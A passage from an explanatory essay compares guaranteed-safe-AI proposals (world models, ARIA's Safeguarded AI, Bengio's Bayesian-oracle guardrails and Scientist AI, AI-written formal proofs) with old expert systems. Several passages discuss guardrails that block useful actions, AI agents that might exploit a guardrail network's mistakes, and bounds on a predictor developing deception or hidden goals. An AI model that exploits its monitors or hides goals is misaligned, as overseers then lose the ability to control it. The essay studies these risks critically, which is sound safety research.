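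The world model can include the dependence, for instance by adding fog as a cause of both failures. If nobody knows how strong the dependence is, the model can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier must check them all. For the two sensors, the worst case is that they always fail together, 1 time in 1,000. A guarantee based on that figure would be sound, but much weaker than one that assumes independence.

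Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. First, a model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a 1,000-step plan that is safe according to the model has a probability of about 0.9 of being safe in reality. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

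The last reply is the strongest, because a reader of an explicit model could notice that fog was missing, while MYCIN's independence assumptions were hidden in its formulas until Adams derived them. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing, since an accurate model might be far too complicated for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to model human behavior both accurately and clearly. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behavior instead of predicting what each person will do.

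Proponents also expect costs to fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new AI system. DEC constantly rewrote XCON's rules, which suggests that keeping the world model current could cost more than verifying new systems. A monitor can detect that the world model has become wrong and switch to a backup system, but someone still has to correct the model.

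### Safeguarded AI turns to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) first directed by David Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, that the demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

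ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had canceled a competition to fund a specialized machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

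Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, says the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false. ARIA canceled a second round of projects on physical systems but will let the first finish. By December 2026 the £59 million program was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.

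The program is therefore no longer mainly a test of whether a world model can keep a powerful AI safe. ARIA says it chose cybersecurity for its urgency and faster results, but the choice also avoids much of the problem of uncertain evidence. Checking whether a program can read memory it should not is mostly a matter of logic, as XCON's configuration work was. Ammann still wants the tools to handle uncertain probabilities and hopes to extend them to power grids, medical devices and scientific models.

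One of the earlier projects resembles knowledge engineering. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they described. Ammann expects this kind of work to matter more as AI takes over the proofs, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and help people review them. One of its open questions is who will maintain the tools after 2027.

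### The most cautious plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher and co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, has worked on a version that keeps many theories of the world at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members' opinions were averaged, the others could outvote that member. Always obeying the most pessimistic member would be safe, but then even a very implausible theory could block any action.

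Suppose an AI is considering an action, and three theories remain after it has learned from its data:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.102, the average probability of harm, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.15 would allow the action. The paper's simpler method instead picks the theory with the largest product, here B, and uses its figure of 0.20, which would block the action. If C is true, even 0.20 is much too low. Bengio and colleagues proved that such underestimates eventually stop if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, but they did not show how much data this takes.

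An AI that acts in the world changes what it observes next, so its observations are not independent draws. For this case they use a stricter method. The program ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those above it. With α = 0.1, it keeps A and B. With α = 0.04, it also keeps C, and the estimate of harm rises to 0.90. The bound is

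true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

It holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory).

The proof relies on the fact that data rarely make the theory that produced them much less probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. Since the theories' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the true theory then always stays on the list.

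This protection can block useful actions. If the true theory starts with a probability of 0.01 and the designer wants 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 can block an action.

The bound also assumes that the original list includes the true theory and that the program calculates the probabilities exactly. Unlike MYCIN's formula, it does not require pieces of evidence to be independent, because each theory assigns a probability to the whole sequence of observations and can include common causes. But if three news reports repeat one interview and every theory on the list treats them as independent, the list does not include the true theory and the guarantee no longer applies.

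### A gambling machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had up to ten visible features, and a hidden pattern determined which features paid. The list of theories covered all 1,024 possible patterns, so it was certain to include the true one, and all were equally probable at first. Rewards also varied at random. A game lasted at most 25 turns and ended early if a reward above a fixed limit made the machine explode. They ran 10,000 games and compared several guardrails.

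For 95 percent confidence in this game, α would have to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The strict method therefore had no clear practical advantage over the average, even in a small world where its assumptions about the list of theories held. The choice of limit also mattered. Even a guardrail given the hidden pattern allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10 percent risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk carry a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

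Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the unsolved problems. Another is that any realistic application would need a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and an AI agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger proposal is an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI and suggests using it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by predicting whether their actions would cause harm. *AI and World Models* (2026), an outside review, notes that the proposal does not specify how much of the world the model should cover.

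LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, produced a more detailed design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most text only as evidence that somebody made a claim. "The newspaper reported that thousands died" goes into the data as a fact, while "thousands died" becomes a separate statement that may be true or false. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that the second statement is true. Another component, called the Explainer, generates further statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.

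This gives the system a way to handle Heckerman's three reports about Chernobyl. The Explainer can suggest that all three came from the same interview. Unlike Shortliffe's method of grouping rules, this doesn't require an engineer to foresee the connection. But the design only requires the Explainer to consider whether each claim is true. If it never suggests the shared interview, the system may still count one source three times. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor explanations that account for several claims at once, and say that this needs testing.

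The design is neurosymbolic in a loose sense, because a network assigns probabilities to explicit statements but does not apply a fixed set of rules. Updating it means adding observations and training a new Predictor instead of editing rules. Someone must still turn raw sources into reliable records, and the paper specifies what that process should achieve but does not provide a finished method.

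To keep the Predictor from developing goals, its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training will nevertheless produce a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by how well each one meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training does not reward such coordination. They have not measured either value, so the formula does not yet give a usable number.

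The bound covers deception and hidden goals, but not mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, which are the kind that MYCIN's critics worried about. It also measures harm against the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the ideal reasoner will miss it too.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use an untrusted AI if its guardrail has to be equally intelligent. LawZero partly accepts this point in its design. Developers can build an agent around the Predictor, with the goal-seeking part in ordinary code that people can inspect, but the proof does not cover the safety of such agents.

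Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has to express its reasoning as statements with consistent probabilities, so a false explanation should increase its training error. They acknowledge that this does not address knowledge that cannot be expressed in words.

### Cheaper proofs

An old objection to all proposals of this kind, that formal proofs take too much expert labor, is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs previously took experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

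*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, describes a method for formally verifying existing software with AI. The libraries being verified already had tests that fed them random data to look for crashes. Claude's proofs covered every input of up to 64 megabytes instead of a random sample, guaranteeing that none would cause a memory error. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

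These proofs were for RISC-V processors, but the method does not seem limited to them. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. Mathematics has seen similar progress. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalize for years.

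Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up along the way. At least for the proof itself, this answers the worry that an unreliable AI cannot help make another AI safe.

Making proofs easier to produce does much less to answer the objections about specifications and world models. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that these are now the bottleneck. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Anthropic could take its specifications from existing tests because everyone agrees that a library should not corrupt its memory. No comparable set of tests defines "harm" for an AI that gives medical advice. A safety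 proof for that AI would also depend on predicting how a patient will react, which a proof about compiled code does not.

### Where the comparison with expert systems fails

Unlike MYCIN's rules, a learned world model can take both its probabilities and its structure from data, so it may include relationships between findings that no expert mentioned. It can also use far more evidence than the Leeds surgeons had. AI can draft the model, so people don't have to write thousands of rules by hand. AI could also help revise it when circumstances change, which might have made a system like XCON much cheaper to maintain.

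These differences matter most where data are plentiful, as in everyday traffic. Catastrophes are rare, and two theories can make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about whether a new action would cause one. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which the AI's records show whether harm occurred under one theory, but only whether a sensor registered it under the other. As long as the sensor works, no amount of data can distinguish the two theories. The designer's starting probabilities then matter as much as an expert's estimates did in the 1970s.

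MYCIN rarely needed exact numbers, but a guarantee about rare failures requires much more accurate ones. If a regulator allowed one joint sensor failure in 100,000, the car in the earlier example would pass because its calculated rate was one in a million. However, fog had raised the true rate to one in 10,000, ten times the limit.
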